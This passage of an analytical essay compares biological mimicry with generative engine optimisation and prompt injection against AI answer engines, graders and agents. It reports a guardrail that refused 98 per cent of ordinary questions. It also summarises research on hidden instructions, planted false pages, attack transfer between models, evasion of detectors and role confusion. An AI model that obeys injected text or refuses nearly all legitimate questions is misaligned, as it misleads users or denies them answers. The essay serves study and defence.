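Galdin and Silbert modelled the labour market before ChatGPT, then removed the written applications that had helped able workers stand out. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Workers as a group lost 4 per cent of their gains from the market, while employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

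Nobody observed these shifts in ability directly. The average winning bid on the real platform fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop in wages. But the number of applicants per job had also more than doubled, which could push prices down even if signalling had not changed.

The evidence is much weaker for answer engines. An engine that had learned to discount GEO should return fewer optimised pages than ordinary search does. Chu and colleagues tested pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for a sample of real queries. For each query, their detector flagged as optimised an average of 9.3 per cent of the pages from Gemini and 7.9 per cent of those from Google Search. The difference is small and is the opposite of what was predicted. But the study compares two systems in one sample. A proper test would involve putting the same questions to the same engine over months or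 years to see whether it came to avoid sources that publishers had learned to exploit.

So the prediction is partly borne out. Employers discounted the signal quickly, but whether answer engines do the same is untested.

### Why a low average leaves some questions exposed

An engine might have little reason to discount web pages if few of them are optimised. Chu and colleagues' detector flagged 898 of the 10,095 pages they could retrieve, or 8.9 per cent. Since the detector makes mistakes in both directions, the true share is

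(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

On one set of test pages, the detector caught 89 per cent of optimised pages and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated true share of optimised pages of about 9 per cent. On the main benchmark, the detector caught 92 per cent of optimised pages and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of ordinary ones, which would lower the estimate to about 5 per cent.

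The share of pages flagged rose from 7 per cent for those last modified in 2024 to 16 per cent for those last modified in 2026. Chu and colleagues warn against reading this as growing use of GEO, because only a fifth of the pages gave a usable date. The detector's errors could also explain the rise. On the main benchmark, it wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of ordinary AI-written pages but under 1 per cent of human-written ones. If recently modified pages are more often AI-written, the detector will flag more of them even if nobody has optimised them.

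Optimised pages need not be false, but suppose that 8.9 per cent of an engine's answers rest on a false page. If the engine gains 1 for each true page it accepts and loses 4 for each false one, accepting every page is better than rejecting every page as long as fewer than 20 per cent are false. Over 1,000 questions, the engine that accepts every page gains 911 and loses 356, for a total of 555.

Suppose ten of those questions are data voids where the only page is a planted one. The engine loses 40 on them, so refusing to answer them would raise its total from 555 to 595. A company could easily overlook an improvement of about 7 per cent, but the low average does not protect the people who ask those ten questions.

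An engine could set a separate standard for each site. Chu and colleagues' detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages, 4 per cent of 434 YouTube pages and 20 per cent of 54 Amazon pages. An engine could use such differences to judge a typical page from each site, but it would not have caught the false airline numbers planted on compromised university and government sites that way. The typical page on those sites is reliable, which makes a planted page look reliable too.

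### Moving to signals that are hard to copy

Cui and colleagues found that when cover letters became less useful, employers on Freelancer.com shifted towards workers' job histories. Biology predicts this kind of move, since a chatbot can write a convincing letter in seconds, but a worker has to find employers, complete jobs and earn good ratings to build up a history.

A signal can be hard to copy and still be a poor guide to what the receiver wants to know. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Work histories also don't help employers judge newcomers, who have not yet won a job on the platform. About 84 per cent of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release were newcomers.

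Egg signatures solve an easier problem than judging quality, because a prinia needs to know only whether an egg is hers. Provenance credentials, call-backs and verified accounts also concern identity or origin. An employee can use them to help check who is giving an order, but an employer cannot use them to judge who writes good code, and a reader cannot use them to judge whether a named author is right.

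A provenance credential relies on a digital signature. The camera or editing program computes a short code from the contents of a file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone changes the file or attaches the signature to a different file. Forgers can't approach a valid signature gradually, the way a parasite's eggs can come to resemble the host's over generations, because an almost correct signature fails the check just as a random one does. But someone who steals the key can still sign a fake, and a camera can produce a valid signature for a photograph of a fake displayed on a screen.

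The harder question is what to make of a file without a credential. If a share a of genuine files arrive with one and fakes never do, then a missing credential has a likelihood ratio of

1 / (1 − a).

At 10 per cent adoption the ratio is 1.1, so a missing credential is almost no evidence of a fake. At 90 per cent it is 10. Suppose that one file in ten is fake and the receiver again gains 1 from accepting a true file and loses 4 from accepting a false one. The receiver should reject files without credentials only when the ratio exceeds 2.25, which requires more than 56 per cent of genuine files to arrive with a credential. A photographer's credential therefore doesn't help if a website strips it from the uploaded picture. If websites stripped credentials from half of all genuine files, the ratio would be only 2 even if every photographer used them.

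This makes early adoption unattractive for victims and helps forgers, who can leave the credential off. Egg signatures don't have this weakness, because a parasite cannot lay an egg without some pattern on its shell.

Call-backs don't need such general adoption, because one company can require its staff to ring a known number before any large payment. The Arup fraud came to light when the employee contacted headquarters, though only after 15 transfers. But a call-back works only if the number comes from a reliable source. The false support numbers in the Dark Sourcery campaign would mislead even a careful customer who asked a chatbot for the bank's number to check a suspicious message.

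Verified accounts likewise depend on whoever verifies them. Twitter gave a verified badge to the fictional congressional candidate. One case doesn't show how often verification fails, but it does show that Twitter itself relied on proxies to judge the candidate.

Google's rules on whole sites suggest another limit, because outsiders don't need to fake a good reputation if they can take over a site that already has one.

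The evidence partly supports the prediction from biology. Employers moved to a signal that is harder to copy, but it was a poor replacement for the one they had lost. The arithmetic and individual cases show how credentials, call-backs and verified accounts can help or fail, but not how well they protect people in practice.

### Detectors against new methods

In 2026, researchers built several systems to detect GEO or limit its effects. The most informative tests use GEO methods new to the system, because an opponent who wants to avoid detection will change tactics.

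Chu and colleagues' benchmark, GEOFlagBench, contains 3,200 texts. Eight families of GEO methods produced 2,000 of them. The other 1,200 are ordinary texts by people or AI, including some human-written texts that AI had only polished. The table shows how many optimised texts each detector caught for three of the methods.

| Detector | Added ranking instructions or persuasive claims | Light rewriting by AI | Rewriting by people |
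|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a language model trained on the benchmark | 51% | 35% | 44% |
| Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| GPTZero, another such detector | 96% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 27% | 7% |

Only ModernBERT had trained on examples from the benchmark. The other four did much worse when people did the rewriting, which suggests that they were partly detecting AI writing rather than GEO. Pangram's high scores have the same explanation, since it also flagged about 81 per cent of ordinary AI-written texts.

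To correct this, Chu and colleagues trained ModernBERT on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when someone applied a GEO method to a text but stay about the same when an AI model only polished the grammar. Accuracy rose from 84 to 93 per cent. The test used new queries, but all eight families of methods appeared in both the training and test data, so the 93 per cent doesn't apply to a method the detector wasn't trained on.

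The benchmark includes a small test of evasion. For two of the families, the researchers also told the rewriting model to avoid obvious signs of optimisation. The share of texts that ModernBERT caught before the paired training then fell from 92 to 82 per cent in one family and from 94 to 85 per cent in the other. Pangram's results hardly changed. But the rewriting models received no feedback from the detectors, and similar feedback greatly helped attackers in the experiments on rankings and automated graders.

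Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, tested whether defences keep a false claim out of a language model's answer. For each of 247 questions, they gave the model five web pages and rewrote one in two ways. One version improved the presentation but kept the facts, while the other also inserted a false claim. This let them check whether a defence blocked falsehoods or just penalised optimised writing.

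Three general-purpose safety tools were almost useless, because the false pages contained no toxic content or hidden instructions. Granite Guardian, which filters harmful passages, made matters worse with the model Llama 4, as more answers moved towards the false claim (74) than away from it (57). Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing honest passages that contradicted the claim. Another tool, NeMo, cut the attacks' success rate with the same model to 0.4 per cent, but only by refusing to answer almost everything, much as a bird could avoid raising cuckoos by throwing out every egg. It refused 98 per cent of questions even when no page had been altered.

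Zheng and colleagues also built their own filter, C-GEO Guard. It converts each passage into an embedding and blocks the passage if the embedding is close to known types of attack. The table shows its results with the model Qwen 3.5, with a partly successful attack counted as half a success.

| Source of the false pages | Success without the filter | Success with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
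| Same AI writer and instructions as in the filter's training | 55.9% | 29.4% | 47% |
| New AI writer, same instructions | 55.7% | 22.1% | 60% |
| New AI writer and independently written instructions | 50.6% | 34.4% | 32% |

Changing the writer alone did not weaken the filter, but changing the instructions as well allowed about a third of attacks to succeed. The filter rarely harmed honest publishers, blocking only 2.2 per cent of passages from pages that had improved their presentation without changing their facts. For all three models, answer quality was practically the same with the filter as without it.

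*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its system, GEO Defender, first trains a ranker to place GEO-rewritten pages below ordinary ones. It then gives the answering model guidelines that another model wrote by comparing successful and failed defences. Across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that relied on the rewritten page fell from 50.3 to 6.2 per cent.

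GEO Defender needed only 36 examples from three GEO methods, and was tested on those three and four new ones. It worked about as well on two of the new methods as on the original three. Its results on the other two varied more between models, but it still gave substantial protection. A simple warning about manipulated sources gave far less protection. With GPT-5.5, the warning lowered the attack rate only from 45 to 36 per cent and made the model use much less of the evidence from honest sources.

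GEO Defender's 6.2 per cent and C-GEO Guard's 34.4 per cent are not comparable, because the two studies count different things as success. Zheng and colleagues counted answers that repeated a false claim. Li and colleagues tested rewritten pages that kept the original facts, and counted answers that used the page as a source. A defence that pushes such pages down the ranking may also demote pages that publishers have rewritten honestly. Li and colleagues measured how much ordinary evidence survived, but unlike Counter-GEO-Bench, their study had no separate group of honestly optimised pages.

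None of the three studies tests an opponent that adapts. The defenders learned from existing GEO methods, but no attacker then studied the new detector and tried to get past it, and Zheng and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The prediction that detection and evasion improve together is therefore untested for GEO. Attackers did adapt to earlier defences for language models and got past most of them, which suggests what a second round might look like.

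## Where does the biological comparison mislead?

Attackers beat earlier defences for language models by studying each one and revising their text until it worked. A cuckoo can't adjust its eggs this way, because mutations change how the eggs look regardless of what the warbler will accept, and a female whose egg is rejected loses that offspring.

### Searching instead of mutating

In the contest between cuckoos and their hosts, forgeries improve slowly, through small changes that must each give the cuckoo an advantage. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot can ask it a question, read the answer, change the planted text and try again, losing almost nothing when a version fails. In GEO-Bench, the method that tested its additions on the deployed system beat those that used a model's inner workings. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)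 describes how GEO companies do this commercially.

Suppose one variant in 10,000 gets past a defence. An attacker who tests 1,000 variants a day should find one in about ten days. A cuckoo population that lays 1,000 eggs a year should need about ten years, and the successful pattern would then have to spread by inheritance. A forecast based on cuckoos would therefore greatly overestimate how much time defenders have.

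Attackers can also train a model to do the searching. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write hidden instructions that work against a leading AI model. The trained attacker then succeeded on the first attempt more often than a fixed attack did against each of six other models. Because its skill carried over, an attacker need not start the search again for each new model.

Even so, the main difference may be speed. GEO-Bench's winning method, which kept and developed its most successful additions, worked much like natural selection. In a commentary on John and colleagues' paper, the management scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu argues that agents can game a proxy because they know more about the task than the regulator does, and think and act faster. John and colleagues reply that proxies also fail when the agents don't think at all. Blind selection can even produce a general method,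 as in the katydid that lures cicadas it has never met. Biology can still suggest which kinds of tricks outsiders will use, but it is a poor guide to how soon they will use them.

### Patches and learned caution

An AI company may need only one good report to defend its users against a deception, even an uncommon one. After Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's results, OpenAI removed them from the search index, which also protected users who had never seen one. In nature, a warbler that recognises foreign eggs passes the ability on to its offspring, so the defence spreads over generations, and only where parasites are common enough to matter. Based on the rare enemy effect, one would expect victims never to develop a defence against an uncommon deception.

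However, many animals learn within a lifetime, and a predator that has learned to avoid a bad-tasting insect resembles a patched system more closely than a warbler does. The match is still imperfect, because each young predator has to learn for itself, whereas a patch can reach every user of a model at once. Like these predators, people who answer the telephone have to learn individually, and the training tested so far has mostly taught them general suspicion.

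A quick patch may also fix very little. Removing a fraudulent site from an index doesn't change the features that made the engine select it. *Climbing the Hill* found that SecOPD, a defence designed to resist attackers who adapt, was still vulnerable to the paper's attacker. Some weaknesses last through several versions of a model. Google's models, for example, have remained susceptible to hidden instructions.

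The freedom to redesign a proxy is less useful when everyone else keeps the old one. John and colleagues give the example of Princeton University, which tried to halt grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. Princeton was in a similar position to a peahen that ignores long tails while other peahens still prefer them. A search company that demanded more proof from every page might likewise lose users to a rival that answered more questions.

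### One model, many users

Each prinia lays eggs with her own pattern, so a forgery that fools one female may fail in the next nest. Millions of people may rely on the same AI model, so a trick that fools it may harm many of them at once. The losses can therefore be sudden and very large, whereas the biology would suggest a steady, moderate rate, such as the half of cuckoo finch eggs that get past their hosts.

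Suppose a forgery has a 50 per cent chance of fooling any one of 1,000 receivers. If they judge independently, the number fooled will almost always be between 450 and 550. If all 1,000 use one model that always gives the same verdict, the number is either 0 or 1,000. The average is 500 in both cases. More generally, if each receiver has a chance s of being fooled and the outcomes for any two of n receivers have a correlation ρ, the variance of the number fooled is

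n · s(1 − s) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 16 to about 159. If an attacker can test a forgery first, they will release it only if it works, so the average of 500 understates the danger.

Using several different models would restore some of the prinias' variety, but only if an attack on one model fails on the others. Three studies tested this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public competition and tried them on every model in the study. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used persuasive text to divert AI agents from their web tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calculated strings of characters that worked on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tried them on seven other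 models.

| Attack that worked on | Model attacked next | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (competition) | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (competition) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (competition) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (competition) | More vulnerable models | 25–64% |
| GPT-5 (persuasive text) | Other models | 82.5% on average |
| Qwen3-4B (string for a single task) | Qwen3-32B | 24.7% |
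| Qwen3-4B (string for a single task) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% |

On Qwen3-4B itself, the single-task strings succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts.

In the competition and the web tests, text that beat a robust model usually beat weaker ones too, but text that beat a weak model rarely worked on a robust one. *It's a TRAP!* concludes that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust model and expect them to work on others. The measured transfer rates are much higher than an ordinary attempt would achieve, because each attack had already succeeded at least once. The competition's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are also based on only 44 attacks.

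Automated graders show the same imbalance. Zhou and colleagues found that hidden instructions developed against GPT-5 raised the scores DeepSeek-Chat gave by 2.72 points, but instructions developed against DeepSeek-Chat raised the scores GPT-5 gave by only 0.15. They suggest that direct commands suit particular models and that role-play transfers more widely. This cannot fully explain the imbalance, since 89 per cent of the instructions developed against GPT-5 in the first round were direct commands.

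An attack that works on one model can carry over better to models with similar training than to models with the same name. *ThinkTrap* (2025) tested prompts that tie up a service by making its model write extremely long answers. The prompts lost much of their effect even between Llama models, but worked well on models fine-tuned on the same examples. On most of the newest models, they produced fewer than 800 tokens, far below the limit of 4,096.

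Some mimics deceive only one kind of host, while others deceive many. The cuckoo finch has separate races for different hosts, because an egg that suits one host would look wrong to another. The katydid's click works on many cicada species because it exploits something their duets share. Calculated strings behave more like the eggs and persuasive text more like the click, so using a variety of models should protect much better against calculated strings than against persuasive text.

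The shared receiver has a parallel in farming. John and colleagues mention weeds that have evolved to resemble crops, where the receiver is the person or herbicide that removes the weeds. If farmers weed many fields in the same way, a disguise that works in one field works in all of them. Wen and colleagues call the similar reliance on one dominant system "algorithmic monoculture".

But people who use the same engine may not get the same sources. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions and reworded versions of them to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. Rewording changed which sites the models cited, and with the Gemini models it did so for every question. The researchers see this as a weakness, because only the top few pages reach the model and a tiny change in score can add or remove one. It also means a planted page may reach one user and miss another who words the question differently. The test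 compared only the sites cited, so it doesn't show how often the advice changed.

### Who runs the receiver and who pays

Unlike a warbler, the company that controls an answer engine's defences may lose little when they fail. Under the acceptance rule, if users gain 1 from a true page and lose 4 from a false one, they do best when the engine stops trusting similar pages once more than 20 per cent are false. If the company gains as much as users from a true page but loses only a quarter as much from a false one, its own threshold is 50 per cent. When 30 per cent are false, users lose an average of 0.5 per answer while the company still gains 0.4. A reader who relied on the warbler comparison would wrongly expect the engine to have stopped trusting those pages.

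Social media companies have faced a conflict of this kind. In another commentary on John and colleagues' paper, Claire Robertson and three other psychologists argue that the platforms promote threatening content because it holds people's attention, even though users often say they would rather not see it. They propose giving more weight to what users say they want. John and colleagues suggest, for example, a button for rejecting a type of content, but add that companies may not provide one because it won't make them money.

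Answer engines do not necessarily tolerate planted pages. Wen and colleagues assume that the company that runs the engine wants to give good answers, and it has a commercial reason to, since users can leave. John and colleagues describe how market competition limits failures inside a firm. A sales department that fakes its figures may bankrupt the company, so managers have a reason to stop it. Users could discipline an engine's owner in the same way by abandoning a misleading engine, but they first have to notice that it misled them. Someone who calls a false bank number may soon find out, but someone who buys a mediocre chair on a paid recommendation may never find out.

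Peter Nonacs, the biologist who raised the example of harmless mimics, argues that a signal's success in nature depends heavily on how large the losses from mistakes are and who bears them. The comparison can therefore include an answer engine, as long as the company's losses and the user's losses are counted separately.

### Orders hidden in text

A cuckoo's egg deceives a warbler by looking like one of its own. The comparison misleads when applied to an order telling an AI grader to praise a paper, because the order doesn't imitate good research. A grader could judge the science perfectly and still follow the order, so better scientific judgement wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

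Some parasites control their hosts' behaviour instead of deceiving them. Certain fungi make infected ants climb a plant and, before dying, clamp their jaws onto it in a place that helps the fungus spread its spores. The fungus gets a particular action from the ant without imitating anything the ant trusts, and in that respect it resembles a hidden instruction more than a cuckoo does. But the fungus changes the ant's body, whereas a hidden instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The fungus is more like a backdoor, which poisoned training data builds into the model itself.

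*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation of hidden instructions that makes them a case of mimicry after all. A language model receives all its input as one stream of text, with labels showing which parts come from the user and which from a web page or another tool. The researchers measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that this depends on how the text sounds, whatever its label. A model can therefore mistake an order on a web page for one from the user.

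In one test, Ye and colleagues planted invented reasoning that models mistook for their own. Attacks on leading models succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the planted reasoning and almost never without it. Before a model had written any tokens, its degree of confusion about who was speaking also predicted whether an attack would work.

On this account, a hidden instruction mimics a genuine order from the user or operator. Mimicry explains why the model accepts the instruction, while parasitic control only loosely describes what happens next. The model's task is then closer to the prinia's than to a peahen's, because it has to recognise whose text it is reading.

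The same trick has commercial uses. According to Wen and colleagues, Microsoft has reported hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links meant to make assistants recommend particular companies.

### When honest and dishonest pages use the same methods

A biologist can usually tell a hoverfly from a wasp by examining it, but examining a web page shows less clearly whether its publisher is honest or malicious. Wen and colleagues point out that both kinds of publisher want to be visible in the AI system's answer, and often use the same methods to get there.

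To apply frequency dependence to web pages, we need to know how many are mimics and how many are originals. Counting optimised pages doesn't give us those numbers, because an optimised page may be accurate. Treating every optimised page as a mimic would lead us to overestimate the loss of trust and miss false pages written in plain prose.

The comparison can still work if we classify each claim instead of each page. A false telephone number is then a mimic of the airline's real number, even if the same page also contains true statements. Classifying by species would cause a similar problem in biology, because some male fish make their red colour from carotenoids while others of the same species use pigments that are easier to obtain.

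This doesn't work for undisclosed promotion, where every statement may be true. A paid review of a good chair imitates an independent, unpaid review. Wen and colleagues warn that sellers who hide their commercial motives can do better than those who advertise openly, which encourages others to hide theirs. Readers also cannot see which pages the engine left out.

### Agreements, laws and audits

Athletes' organisations can ban doping, but animals cannot agree to limit a competition that wastes their energy. Newborn opossums race to their mother's teats, and the slowest die if there are not enough teats. One naturalist saw 18 reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. According to John and colleagues, marsupial infants have evolved exceptionally strong forearms for this race, and other parts of their bodies are less developed as a result. If they could all agree to halve the size of their front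 paws, the same infants would win and all of them would save energy.

Competing publishers are in a similar position, since their spending on gaming cancelled out in the earlier model. Among animals, the escalation would stop only when its burden became too great, whereas publishers could agree on limits or a government could impose them.

People can also choose not to game a proxy they could easily exploit. John and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants gamed instructions they saw as arbitrarily imposed, but stopped when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair. Clear instructions and fair procedures may therefore help a conference that relies on its authors and reviewers, but they offer little protection against scammers, who never shared the goal the proxy is meant to serve.

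US consumer protection rules require clear labels on paid advertisements. Wen and colleagues propose extending such labels to AI answers that draw on a source with a clear commercial tie, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in the page's code. Critics object that labels will sometimes be wrong and may make readers distrust true information. Wen and colleagues would therefore use only unambiguous signs and test the labels on readers first. But a seller who wants to hide the tie can leave those signs out, so the labels would mainly mark sellers who had already disclosed something.

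Laws thus rely on proxies too. John and colleagues describe how companies find ways around regulations and governments respond by adding more. Even so, law gives victims a power that warblers lack, because outsiders can inspect the receiver and demand changes. Wen and colleagues suggest asking several engines the same questions daily for two weeks, then weekly, and recording the answers and citations. They estimate that this audit would cost about $50 to $300.

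### Whose goal has the proxy failed?

John and colleagues accept that whether a proxy has failed depends on the chosen regulator, goal and agent. Nonacs had objected to their example of peahens that prefer long tails even when the tails make males less healthy. Tail length fails as a proxy if a peahen's goal is healthy sons, but it succeeds if her goal is as many grandchildren as possible, because sons with long tails attract more mates.

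John and colleagues call this view completely valid, but also think it useful to consider the whole population. They imagine peafowl on another island, where a predator catches males with unusually long tails. Other things being equal, those birds would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average. A preference for long tails that helps each peahen may therefore harm the population.

Judging the AI cases also depends on whose goal is used. A paid recommendation that sells more chairs is a success for the seller and a failure for a buyer who wanted neutral advice. For the company, it could be either, depending on whether its goal is good advice, more use or more profit. Tuomas Pernu, a philosopher who also commented on the paper, asks who decides what counts as a goal, since one system's failure can be another's success. Biological terms can describe the result for each party but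 give no basis for deciding whose goal should count.

Even with an agreed goal, failure is not automatic. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two valuable features, x and y, and a true value of x + y. Resources are limited, so

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

and neither feature can fall below zero. The proxy counts only x. Maximising it eventually drives y to zero and x to about 4.25. If both features start at 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

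A contest that rewards clarity but not accuracy could leave readers slightly better off if the pages were poor to begin with, and much worse off if they were good. Neth points out that an influential earlier proof of harm assumes that the neglected feature, here accuracy, can fall far enough, so a firm minimum standard of accuracy could prevent the worst result.

### Are natural signals mostly honest?

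Biologists disagree about how common lasting deception is in nature. Many assume that an established signal is honest unless there is evidence against it, because natural selection should have eliminated receivers that kept responding to false signals. According to costly signalling theory, a well-known version of this view, wasteful displays are reliable because fitter animals can sustain more of them. John and colleagues report that many ecologists treat the theory as a scientific principle, while its critics call it an "erroneous hypothesis".

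The rival view, which goes back to Darwin, is that a preference for a beautiful trait can spread together with the trait, even if the trait is unrelated to health or strength. John and colleagues observe that conclusions often depend on which parts of the system a researcher assumes are at equilibrium, where no party would gain by changing.

These views lead to different predictions for AI. If the first is right, a proxy that has lasted for years is probably still informative, since receivers would otherwise have abandoned it. Employers on Freelancer.com behaved this way when they quickly discounted tailored applications. If the second is right, people may go on rewarding a proxy because everyone else does, as universities do with journal prestige. Models, ranking rules and methods of attack now change within months, so an answer engine's proxies may be far from any equilibrium, and the fact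 that they are still in use is weak evidence that they are reliable.
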